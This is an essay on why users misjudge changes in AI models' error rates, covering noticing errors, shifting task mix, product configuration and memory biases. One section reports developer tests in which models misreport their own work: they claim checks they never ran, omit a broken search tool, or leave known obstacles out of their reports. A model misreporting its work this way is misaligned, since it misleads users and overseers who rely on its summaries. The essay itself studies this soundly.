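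Doctors were less likely to reject CORA's wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. In 48 of the 92 cases, the doctor had the right answer before seeing CORA's wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, chatbots that search the web also attach sources to wrong answers, and a wrong answer with a relevant-looking source is probably among the hardest errors to notice.

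The doctors also rejected CORA's answer in 61 cases in which it was right and they were wrong, about one in ten of its correct answers. Excluding cases in which both were wrong, the doctors overruled CORA 92 times (by coincidence, also the number of its wrong answers), and CORA was right in two thirds of those cases. If CORA's error rate halved and the doctors behaved the same way, the share of answers they overruled would fall only from 12.5% to about 11%. A doctor who judged CORA by how often they disagreed with it would hardly notice the improvement.

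Feeling certain doesn't help users notice errors much either. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians working with a system that suggested diagnoses were right 62.5% of the time when the system's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the system switched on (a difference that narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold), but their confidence didn't follow the accuracy of its suggestions.

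### How an error comes to light

A user who doesn't recognise an error while reading may still run into its consequences. How soon that happens depends on the kind of error:

| Error | What reveals it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code that fails to run | An error message | Within seconds |
| A link to a page that doesn't exist | A click | As soon as somebody clicks |
| Code that runs but gives a wrong total | A figure known from elsewhere | Days or months later, if ever |
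| A wrong date in a fluent paragraph | Knowing the date, or looking it up | Usually never |
| An omission | Knowing what should have been there | Usually never |

A programmer quickly notices the first kind of error in the table because the code won't run, and a cook finds out when the meal is eaten. An analyst who puts a wrong founding date on a slide finds out only if someone in the audience knows the date and tells her. If she was only reading about the company out of interest, she gets no feedback. A programmer and a historian could therefore use the same model, meet errors equally often, and disagree about how often it is wrong.

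Even easy checks work only if someone makes them, as the fake references in published papers show. Omissions are even harder to catch, and they don't count as hallucinations, because the model hasn't said anything false. But a contract summary that leaves out the penalty clause can do as much damage as one that misquotes it.

A coherent reply is weak evidence of a correct one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, in conversations of 100 turns. Each model had to keep track of something like the stock in several warehouses. When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. The logical coherence of the replies fell far less, as did the agreement between repeated answers to the same question,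 which Şenol measured only for GPT-4o-mini. A user who judged the replies by their coherence would have had little warning that accuracy had dropped so far. Today's best models may well stay accurate for longer.

Slow feedback also makes new models look better than they are. Suppose the analyst finds half of the errors she ever notices on the same day, and the other half three months later, when a client queries a number. In an ordinary month with the old model, she saw that month's quick errors and slow ones from three months earlier. In her first month with a new model, she sees only its quick errors. If she correctly blames the old model for the slow errors still coming in, the new model will seem to make half as many errors, even if its error rate is the same.

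### Why the noticing rate may fall as models improve

People watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. Researchers call this automation complacency, and much of the early work on it concerned pilots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites complacency as one reason autopilots failed to eliminate crashes. It also describes a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

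The same thing could happen to the analyst. Suppose she catches every error in the quarter of her answers that she checks and a fifth of the errors in the rest. She then notices 25% + 75% × 20% = 40% of all errors. After a good few weeks, she cuts her checks from five answers a day to two and notices only 28%. If the true error rate stays at 10%, the errors she notices fall from 4% of answers to 2.8%. She sees 30% fewer errors even though the model hasn't changed, and she may take this as a reason to check even less.

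Radiologists can overlook wrong suggestions even with the mammogram in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the difference.

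Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even for someone who is still trying. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who hardly ever find anything give up on each image sooner and more readily decide that nothing is there. Reading differs somewhat from this task, because a wrong date looks just like a right one, whereas anyone who looks at the right spot can recognise a gun. But if the effect carries over to reading, users of a model that makes fewer errors will also miss a larger share of them.

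It would also mean that the experiments above overstate how often users notice errors in everyday use. Errors made up two thirds of the answers in the studies by Nahar and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and an eighth of CORA's answers. By OpenAI's count, gpt-5-thinking already made a major error in fewer than 5% of its responses in August 2025.

The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Suppose the old model makes an obvious error in 5% of its responses and a subtle one in another 5%, and a user notices 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. She notices errors in 4.5% of responses. A new model then cuts the obvious errors to 1% and leaves the subtle ones at 5%. She is as good as before at noticing each kind, so she now notices errors in 1.3% of responses. The true error rate has fallen by 40%, from 10% to 6%, but the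 rate of errors she notices has fallen by 71%.

Developers have good reason to fix obvious errors first, since people complain about those. The only hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The first measure can pick up errors that users overlooked, but the test will rarely include topics on which models make only subtle errors.

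### Failures missing from the model's own report

Many users now give a model a whole task, such as fixing a program or compiling a spreadsheet, and read only the summary it writes at the end. Whether they notice an error depends largely on whether it is reported in the summary.

OpenAI has two tests of whether a model misreports its own work. One gives the model coding tasks and counts misleading statements in its final message, such as a claim to have run a check that it never ran. The other gives it a task that requires web search while the search tool is broken, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on the coding tasks, and failed to mention the broken search tool about ten times as often. The rates should be lower in ordinary use, because OpenAI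 chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage it.

The next release, by contrast, was worse in one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, reports in its overview that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as Mowshowitz relates in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the card. The overview doesn't give the size of the increase, so it could be slight.

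A user who relies on a model's summaries can mistake even a modest drop in the share of failures they mention for progress. Suppose a model fails at 10% of its tasks and its summaries mention 80% of those failures. The user learns of failures in 8% of tasks. If the next version fails just as often but its summaries mention only 60% of the failures, she learns of failures in 6% of tasks, and the failure rate appears to have fallen by a quarter. Conversely, a model that discloses more of its failures will seem to fail more often, and users may complain about a release that is better for them. To tell whether the error rate has changed, users have to check the work itself by opening the files or running the tests again.

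### What experience teaches

Experienced users can answer much of this by saying that they know where to look for errors, and the mammogram experiment partly supports them. Very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong, more than twice the share that beginners did. But they rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it. Their experience was also in reading mammograms, and none of them had used this system before. Someone can use a chatbot for two years without becoming an expert on the subjects it writes about.

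Doctors at work may also defer to a model less than doctors in experiments do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. The researchers tested whether notes by physicians who had PreA's help could be distinguished from notes by physicians who didn't, and the result was close to chance. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying PreA's text, but it doesn't show how many of PreA's errors they would have caught.

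Long use of a model does teach a user which requests tend to go wrong. The analyst's old model made errors in 30% of its responses about obscure private companies and only 2% of the rest. If she has learned this, she can check only the four answers a day about obscure companies and catch 79% of all the errors. A newcomer who checked four answers at random would catch only 20%. This is a good reason to ask an experienced user where a model is weak.

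Knowing where a model tends to go wrong helps an experienced user find errors, but it helps her less in judging whether the error rate has fallen. While she is still learning where to look, she notices a growing share of the errors, which can hide a real improvement in the model. Once she has learned, her knowledge describes the old model. Suppose a fifth of the responses she gets are about obscure companies, and a new model makes errors in 10% of those, down from 30%, but in 6% of routine responses, up from 2%. The overall error rate has fallen by only about a tenth, from 7.6% to 6.8%. If she still checks only the responses about obscure companies, the errors she finds have fallen by two thirds.

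## Changes in what people ask and in the product they use

In the example so far, obscure companies have made up a fifth of the analyst's requests whichever model she was using, but real users aren't so consistent. Her overall error rate is the average of the model's error rates on each kind of request, weighted by her task mix (the proportions of easy and hard requests she makes). If the mix changes, her overall error rate changes, even if the model stays the same.

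### When every error rate halves and the total rises

Suppose the old model makes errors in 4% of responses to easy requests and 20% of responses to hard ones. A new model halves both rates. Meanwhile, the analyst has grown more ambitious, and the share of her requests that are easy has fallen from 80% to 30%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy requests | 4% | 2% |
| Error rate on hard requests | 20% | 10% |
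| Share of easy requests | 80% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2% | 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6% |

The new model errs half as often on both kinds of request, yet she meets slightly more errors than before. If she tells a colleague that the model hasn't improved, she is wrong, even though she is describing her experience accurately. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined, because the groups make up different shares of the two totals.

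The paradox disappears if she compares the models separately on easy and hard requests. She can also compare them on the same mix of tasks. On her old mix, the new model would have an error rate of 3.6%, half the old model's 7.2%. On her new mix, the old model would have an error rate of 15.2%, twice the new model's 7.6%. The second comparison is probably more useful to her because it describes the work she does now.

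A smaller change in the mix would hide only part of the improvement. If hard requests had risen from 20% to 40% of the total, her overall rate would have fallen from 7.2% to 5.2%, a drop of 28% instead of 50%. If they had risen to 65%, she would have seen no change.

Splitting her answers by difficulty leaves fewer in each group, but she also needs fewer to detect the change on hard requests. By the earlier formula, she needs about 200 checked answers in each period to detect the fall from 20% to 10% on hard requests, and about 1,140 to detect the fall from 4% to 2% on easy ones. She makes four hard requests a day with the old model, so she could check 200 in 50 days if she checked nothing else. She would then learn nothing about easy requests, on which a new model can be worse. She also has to label a request as hard before she reads the answer, because a request is likely to look harder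 once the model has failed on it.

### How much the kind of request matters

In real use, some kinds of request go wrong much more often than others. Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify a million anonymised conversations from November 2025 for the January edition of its *Economic Index*, a regular report on how people use Claude. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about everyday personal tasks and 61% of those about software development. Claude was judging its own work, and a conversation can fail for reasons other than a false statement, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate.

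The mix of requests changes even within a week. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), around 35% of conversations are personal on weekdays and nearly half are at weekends. People who try a new model over its first weekend may therefore judge it on easier requests than those they gave the old model at work.

The January data also show that Claude succeeded less often in countries where people's prompts took more education to understand. Anthropic suggests this is because more educated populations attempt harder tasks. Across American states, Claude succeeded more often where prompts took more education to understand, but this relationship was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for other differences between the states.

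### Requests that grow with trust

A user who finds that a model handles short tasks well will probably try longer ones. Anthropic found that when other software sent the requests, Claude succeeded on around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% of tasks that would take five hours or more. In chat, where users can correct the model, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Anthropic warns that better models might not raise these figures, because users may respond by trying harder versions of similar tasks.

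This makes sorting her requests less useful to the analyst. If a "company profile" used to mean one paragraph and now means ten pages, she will be comparing different tasks under the same label.

Experienced users seem to hand over more of the work in some products and less in others. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers Anthropic's study of its programming tool Claude Code, reports that new users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. For chat, Anthropic (2026) found the opposite in the March edition of the *Economic Index*. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than others to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work on it with Claude step by step. The share of chat conversations in which users gave Claude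 a task to complete also fluctuated over time, rising from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then falling to 32% in November.

People also make more requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. At a constant error rate, they would see 50% more errors a day, and the rate would have to fall by a third to keep the number of errors the same. Someone who remembers how many errors she saw in a week, but not how much she used the model, could miss a large improvement. OpenAI also found that users had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months, but this count is cumulative, so it doesn't show whether they still used ChatGPT for all of them.

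Users' requests sometimes change at the same time as the model. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 300 regular ChatGPT users in Europe and the United States for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share about health was 33% higher. If these users felt that GPT-4o made fewer or more errors, part of the difference could come from asking it more about health and less about programming.

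### Changing users or new users?

Individuals may change less than these totals suggest. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of requests to 49%, while research and text generation grew. Most of the change came from newcomers who used Copilot differently from the start. Individuals changed about a third as much as the whole population did, and the number of different purposes for which a person used Copilot fell.

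Hicke and Tomlinson report that another study of chat logs, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) by Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, also found that habits form early. People's ways of expressing themselves to a chatbot took shape in the first three to five conversations, according to their account of the study.

Six months is short compared with the analyst's two years, and an average can hide individual changes in opposite directions. But the Copilot result makes it less likely that an ordinary user's share of easy tasks would fall from 80% to 30% without her noticing, although a change of job or a new project could still cause such a shift.

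Groups are more exposed to this problem than individuals. Suppose a company gives its chatbot to the marketing department and, a year later, to the legal department. The staff's overall opinion of the chatbot may get worse because the lawyers ask harder questions, even if every marketer is getting better answers than before. The same can happen in an online forum that attracts many new members.

### Users who learn to avoid errors

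A model can look better than it is if a user stops asking about things it gets wrong, or starts to supply documents that contain the answer.

The analyst's old model made errors on 30% of requests about obscure companies, which were four in every twenty, and on 2% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 7.6%. If she looks up half of the obscure companies herself, only two in every eighteen of her remaining requests are about obscure companies, and her error rate falls by a third, to 5.1%, with the same model. If she also attaches the company's accounts to those two requests, and this cuts the error rate on them to 10%, her overall rate falls to 2.9%. If she picked up these habits gradually, she could easily credit the improvement to the latest release.

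She may also write better prompts. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Within the same narrow type of task, the gap was about 3 points, so part of the difference came from the tasks experienced users chose. With further controls, including country and choice of model, the gap was about 4 points.

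The remaining gap could mean that people learn to use Claude well. But those who got poor results may have left before six months, and early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with. The Copilot study offers some support for the last explanation. Its most active users already behaved differently in their early conversations, and the share of tasks completed rose by only 0–2% over a typical person's use, though Hicke and Tomlinson's measure of completion was rather unreliable.

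One person would hardly notice a gain of 4 percentage points. To detect a gain of that size over the 67% success rate that Anthropic found in chat in November 2025, she would need to check about 2,100 conversations before the change and another 2,100 after it.

Prompts do not always get clearer, either. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect and fragmentary. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points away from stating explicitly what the model should do. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now expect the model to work out what they mean. If people give better models vaguer instructions, they will see less of the improvement than they would with their old prompts.

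### What new requests do to an old model

A model can also do worse because users' requests have come to differ from those it learned from. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, define prompt shift as a measurable difference between the prompts used to fine-tune a model and those it receives after release. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions. They used English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.

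Seegmiller and Preum first measured how similar sets of prompts were, on a scale where 1 means the same distribution. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places averaged only 0.05.

They then fine-tuned three small open models on prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's responses with those of a version fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test, using GPT-4o to judge which response was better.

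The mismatched model lost an average of 73% of these contests across all settings. This figure does not measure a fall in accuracy. The model lost most often, about 88% of the time, when the prompts came from different groups of users or different places. When the prompts differed only in time, it lost 44% and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. Excluding ties, it lost about 54%, which is close to even, although its disadvantage tended to grow with the delay.

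GPT-4o judged the quality of whole responses rather than counting factual errors, and the models were far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a year of changing requests would noticeably raise a leading model's error rate. Its results for different groups are a better reason for caution, because they suggest one group's experience of a model may not predict another's well.

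### Complaints from one version to the next

Changes in what users complain about can be just as misleading. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 failures that people encountered while running or fine-tuning open models, which anyone can download. Users had reported these failures on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs.

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, two generations of Meta's open models, the share of reports that concerned wrong output rather than crashes or other problems rose from 14.0% to 29.4%. Someone who saw only these percentages might think that Llama 3 made twice as many errors. But the total number of reports fell by 68%, so reports of wrong output fell by about a third. (The numbers are small: the percentages fit 15 such reports for Llama 2 and ten for Llama 3.)

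For Alibaba's Qwen models, by contrast, the total number of reports barely changed, from 245 for Qwen to 247 for Qwen2.5, while reports of wrong output rose from about 51 to 99. Neither comparison gives an error rate, because the number of reports also depends on how many people used each version and how much they used it. Also, when a program stops crashing, more of its users get far enough to see a wrong answer.

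Most of the wrong output was garbled or repetitive text, so few of these reports were about hallucinations. Of the 239 reports of wrong output across all the models, Yu and colleagues traced 130 to incompatible software or incorrect settings, and another 41 to faults in the code that prepares text for the model and handles its output. A downloaded model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change, but its output can still get worse when someone updates the software around it.

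### One product name, many configurations

People who use ChatGPT or Claude rarely know much about the software around the model. The company can change that software, or replace the model, and keep the same name in the menu.

Web search, for example, cut GPT-5.1 Thinking's error rate per response by about 30% in OpenAI's tests. If ChatGPT started searching the web more often, users would probably encounter fewer errors, and some would say the model had become more knowledgeable.

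Automatic routing can have a similar effect. Suppose GPT-5's router sends 20% of the analyst's requests to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast one. If the reasoning model's error rate is 4.8% and the fast model's is 11.6%, regardless of which requests they get, her overall error rate is 10.2%. If OpenAI adjusts the router to send half of her requests to the reasoning model, her overall rate falls by about a fifth, to 8.2%, although neither model has changed.

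Models can also spend more or less time reasoning before they answer, depending on a setting often called reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *AI for human agency*, the typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much thinking power as the typical user. Two colleagues comparing their experiences of ChatGPT may therefore be judging answers that took very different amounts of computation. If OpenAI lowers the default effort, people who choose their own setting may notice nothing while everyone else gets worse answers.

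The system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds before the user's first message, can change errors too, for instance by asking for shorter answers or for more readiness to admit uncertainty. (Changes to Claude Code that came to light in April 2026, described in a later section, show how much such product decisions can matter.)

People also work differently in different products built on the same models. Anthropic reports that the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in its chat products has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also use Opus, the most capable model class in these data, 54% of the time, compared with 10% in the chat products. Even with the same class of model, Claude Code users leave more decisions to Claude. If a programmer using Claude Code and a marketing manager using the chat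 products both say "Claude makes fewer errors now", they may be using different models and supervising them to different degrees.

Simpson's paradox can also arise when users choose the model themselves. Anthropic found that paying users of Claude's chat service used Opus for 55% of computing tasks but only 45% of educational ones. Someone who saves her hardest work for the best model may find that it fails as often as the cheaper one and wrongly conclude that it isn't worth the money.

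New features also lead people to make new kinds of request. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages that involved making, analysing or finding images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A user who starts sending photographs of charts will see errors that couldn't occur when she sent only text.

### What a user can see

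Some of these changes leave visible signs, but others don't:

| Change | What the user can see |
|---|---|
| Web search | Usually links in the answer or a notice that the model searched |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, if she chooses it; a new default may show only in longer or shorter waits |
| Automatic routing | Sometimes a label with the model's name, otherwise perhaps a difference in speed |
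| System prompt | Nothing directly, unless the company publishes it; the style of the answers may change |
| A new version under the same name | Nothing reliable without a dated version identifier |

The last row matters most to people who use a model through a programming interface. Model developers often offer both a general name, which they can redirect to a newer version, and a dated name for a particular snapshot. Someone who uses the general name may start getting a different model without changing any code. Someone who uses the dated name keeps the same model, and she can usually control the reasoning effort, the search tool and her own instructions. She can then give two versions the same prompts under the same conditions, which also removes task drift as a factor.

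The analyst can't control most of this in the ordinary ChatGPT app, so she can only judge the product as a whole, which may be all she needs. If ChatGPT gives her fewer wrong answers to the same kinds of question, it matters little to her work whether the model improved or the app searched more often. But it matters to a colleague who uses the same model without search, because he may get none of the improvement.

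## Memory for past errors and standards that rise

Even if the analyst asks the same kinds of question for two years, in an app where only the model changes, she has to compare this month's errors with those of a model she no longer uses. Unless she kept records, she knows the old error rate only from memory, and her idea of a good answer may have changed since then.

### Counting without trying

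People seem to unintentionally keep a rough count of how often things happen. In *Automatic processing of fundamental information*, Hasher and Zacks (1984) reviewed the evidence and argued that memory stores frequency automatically. In the laboratory, instructions, practice, age and ability usually made no difference to how well people remembered frequency. In *Truly incidental encoding frequency information*, Hasher, Zacks and colleagues (1987) tested people who had no reason to remember anything. The participants solved anagrams, completed sentences or named pictures, and could then reliably judge how often each item had appeared, although they hadn't known they would be asked.

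This is encouraging for the analyst, who never set out to count errors. But the people in these experiments saw the same few items repeatedly, whereas the errors she sees are all different. She also has to remember which model made each error and roughly how many answers she read in the same period, and she can't remember errors she didn't notice.

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe how people often judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. People are also good at judging how much they could recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess and the average number named correlated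 at 0.93.

Judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind fails when something other than frequency makes them easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

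Both accounts can be right. The analyst may have a fair sense of how often the model invented a source, because that is one recognisable event. If a colleague asks how often it "makes things up", she is more likely to search her memory for examples, and an invented figure that a client spotted in a meeting will come to mind before ten wrong dates that she quietly corrected. She may therefore overrate the new model if the old one invented that figure, and underrate it if the new one did.

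In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and memorable events also affected these judgments. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, an online essay about the heuristic, people thought that accidents killed about as many as disease, which kills about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide is twice as common. People couldn't correct for these influences even when told to. Pachur (2024) has since re-examined the 1978 conclusions in *The perception of dramatic risks*, whose subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is less critical of people's judgment.

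Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. If this applies to errors by AI models, it will make improvements look smaller. Someone who remembers a 10% error rate as 8% and perceives a 2% rate as 3% will see an 80% fall as one of about 63%.

### How soon people notice a change

Some experiments directly study how people track a changing rate. Participants watch a series of random draws, such as red and green circles from a box, and keep adjusting their estimate of the share that are red. The true share changes from time to time without warning. In a 2014 experiment of this kind, Gallistel and colleagues also let participants say when they thought the box had changed.

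People follow the hidden share fairly accurately, but they keep the same estimate for many draws and then change it in one step. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, found the same pattern when the share changed gradually. If opinions about AI models form this way, the analyst may think "about one in ten" for weeks and then suddenly "hardly ever", so the day she changes her mind would be a poor guide to when the model changed.

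The delay depends mostly on the size of the change, and it is possible to calculate how fast an ideal observer could be. Suppose she knows the old error rate and also what the new rate will be if the model has improved. After each checked answer, she works out how much more probable the answers since the release are at the new rate than at the old one. For a fall from 10% to 5%, each correct answer multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each error halves it. She announces a fall when the ratio reaches 20. If the model hasn't changed, she will do so at most 5% of the time, however often she looks. If it has, the average delay is:

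| Fall in the error rate | Checked answers before she announces it | Days, at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | about 9 | 2 |
| 30% to 10% | about 27 | 5 |
| 10% to 5% | about 180 | 36 |
| 8.8% to 5.8% | about 480 | 96 |
| 2% to 1% | about 960 | 192 |

These delays are shorter than the periods calculated earlier because she knows both rates in advance, which no real user does. People in the laboratory can do well partly because they see many draws in quick succession and learn the result of each one immediately, whereas the analyst gets five results a day.

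In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) had people judge whether a hidden system had changed, in 20 rounds of ten periods each. On average people improved with experience, but the improvement was significant in some of the 12 environments tested and virtually absent in others. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. A programmer whose code either runs or fails gets fairly consistent feedback, so two years of use may teach her to notice changes. An analyst who hears about some wrong figures months later, and never hears about most of them, has less to learn from.

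Experience also removed only part of a bias that Li and colleagues call system neglect. People react to the latest signals and pay too little attention to how noisy those signals are and how often the system changes. They therefore overreact when signals are noisy and changes are rare. A user between two releases is in roughly that situation, and she may take one bad afternoon as a sign that the company has altered the model.

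### A past that fits the belief

The psychologist Michael Ross argued that people often reconstruct their past by starting from the present and working backwards, using a theory about how much has changed. In an experiment that he and Michael Conway published in 1984, students who took a study skills course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. The course did not improve their grades, but the students believed they had improved because they remembered starting out worse.

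The analyst believes, with good reason, that AI models improve. Suppose she noticed errors in 4% of the old model's responses and notices the same share in the new model's. If she reconstructs the old figure from her belief, she may remember it as 6% and report that errors have fallen by a third. A colleague who is convinced that companies quietly make their models worse could remember the old figure as lower than it was and report that errors have risen.

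A launch announcement can affect a user's impression of a model as it forms. If she has just read that the new model makes half as many false claims, she may check fewer answers, accept an odd-looking figure, and dismiss a real error as bad luck. She then counts fewer errors and tells her colleagues that the announcement was right. To measure the effect, a researcher could tell half of a group of users that they had a new model when they didn't, and compare how many errors the two halves reported.

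### Developers who thought AI made them faster

A randomised trial provides good evidence that expectations can survive experience, though it concerns speed rather than errors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

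| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

So the developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points, and weeks of using the tools had barely changed their opinion. The measurement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% increase is far from a 20% saving.

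Sampling noise doesn't explain why the developers were, on average, far too optimistic. Each did about fifteen tasks of widely varying length, roughly half of them with AI, which is too few to measure a 19% effect. But noise would have made some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and those errors would have tended to cancel out in the average.

They could also tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it, which they never saw. The analyst has a similar difficulty when she asks whether the old model would have got today's question wrong.

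Becker and colleagues couldn't determine why the developers felt faster. Screen recordings showed that when using AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for less time.

The trial covered 16 people working on large projects they knew very well, with tools that are now old. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. Later data support this caution. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for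 the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence of the speed-up's size and thinks they probably understate it. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Taken at face value, though, the 18% is close to what the original developers had believed all along. The claim "AI saves me about a fifth of my time" was false in spring 2025 and may well have been true by the end of the year, but a listener couldn't have detected the change from how confident the developers were.

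None of this measures how well people judge error rates. A developer could misjudge her speed and still know how often the code fails, because she can notice each failure but can only judge time saved by comparison. The trial is evidence that experienced people can use a tool for weeks, form a confident opinion about its effect on their own work, and be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

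The closest thing to evidence on remembered progress with AI also comes from METR, which surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent to METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, from memory, and 2.5 times for March 2027, as a forecast. The remembered figure matches what other people reported at the time, which is some evidence that respondents' memories weren't heavily distorted. But METR didn't survey the same people in 2025, so we don't know what they would have said then.

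METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, knowing about a bias helps people correct for it at least a little. The staff may also have overcorrected, or they may do different work.

### Unchanged models, harsher votes

A user who says a model has got worse is comparing it with a standard, and that standard can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting, so they can't favour a model because of its reputation or launch announcement.

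Many of the models on the site were frozen, meaning that they did not change. These included dated snapshots and models with fixed open weights. Chen and colleagues took the 1,260,967 votes cast on pairs of frozen models from May 2023 to August 2024 and compared each pair only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month within the same pair.

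Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so the long-run trend comes from many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. This is the simplest evidence in the study and perhaps the most convincing, since it needs no statistical model.

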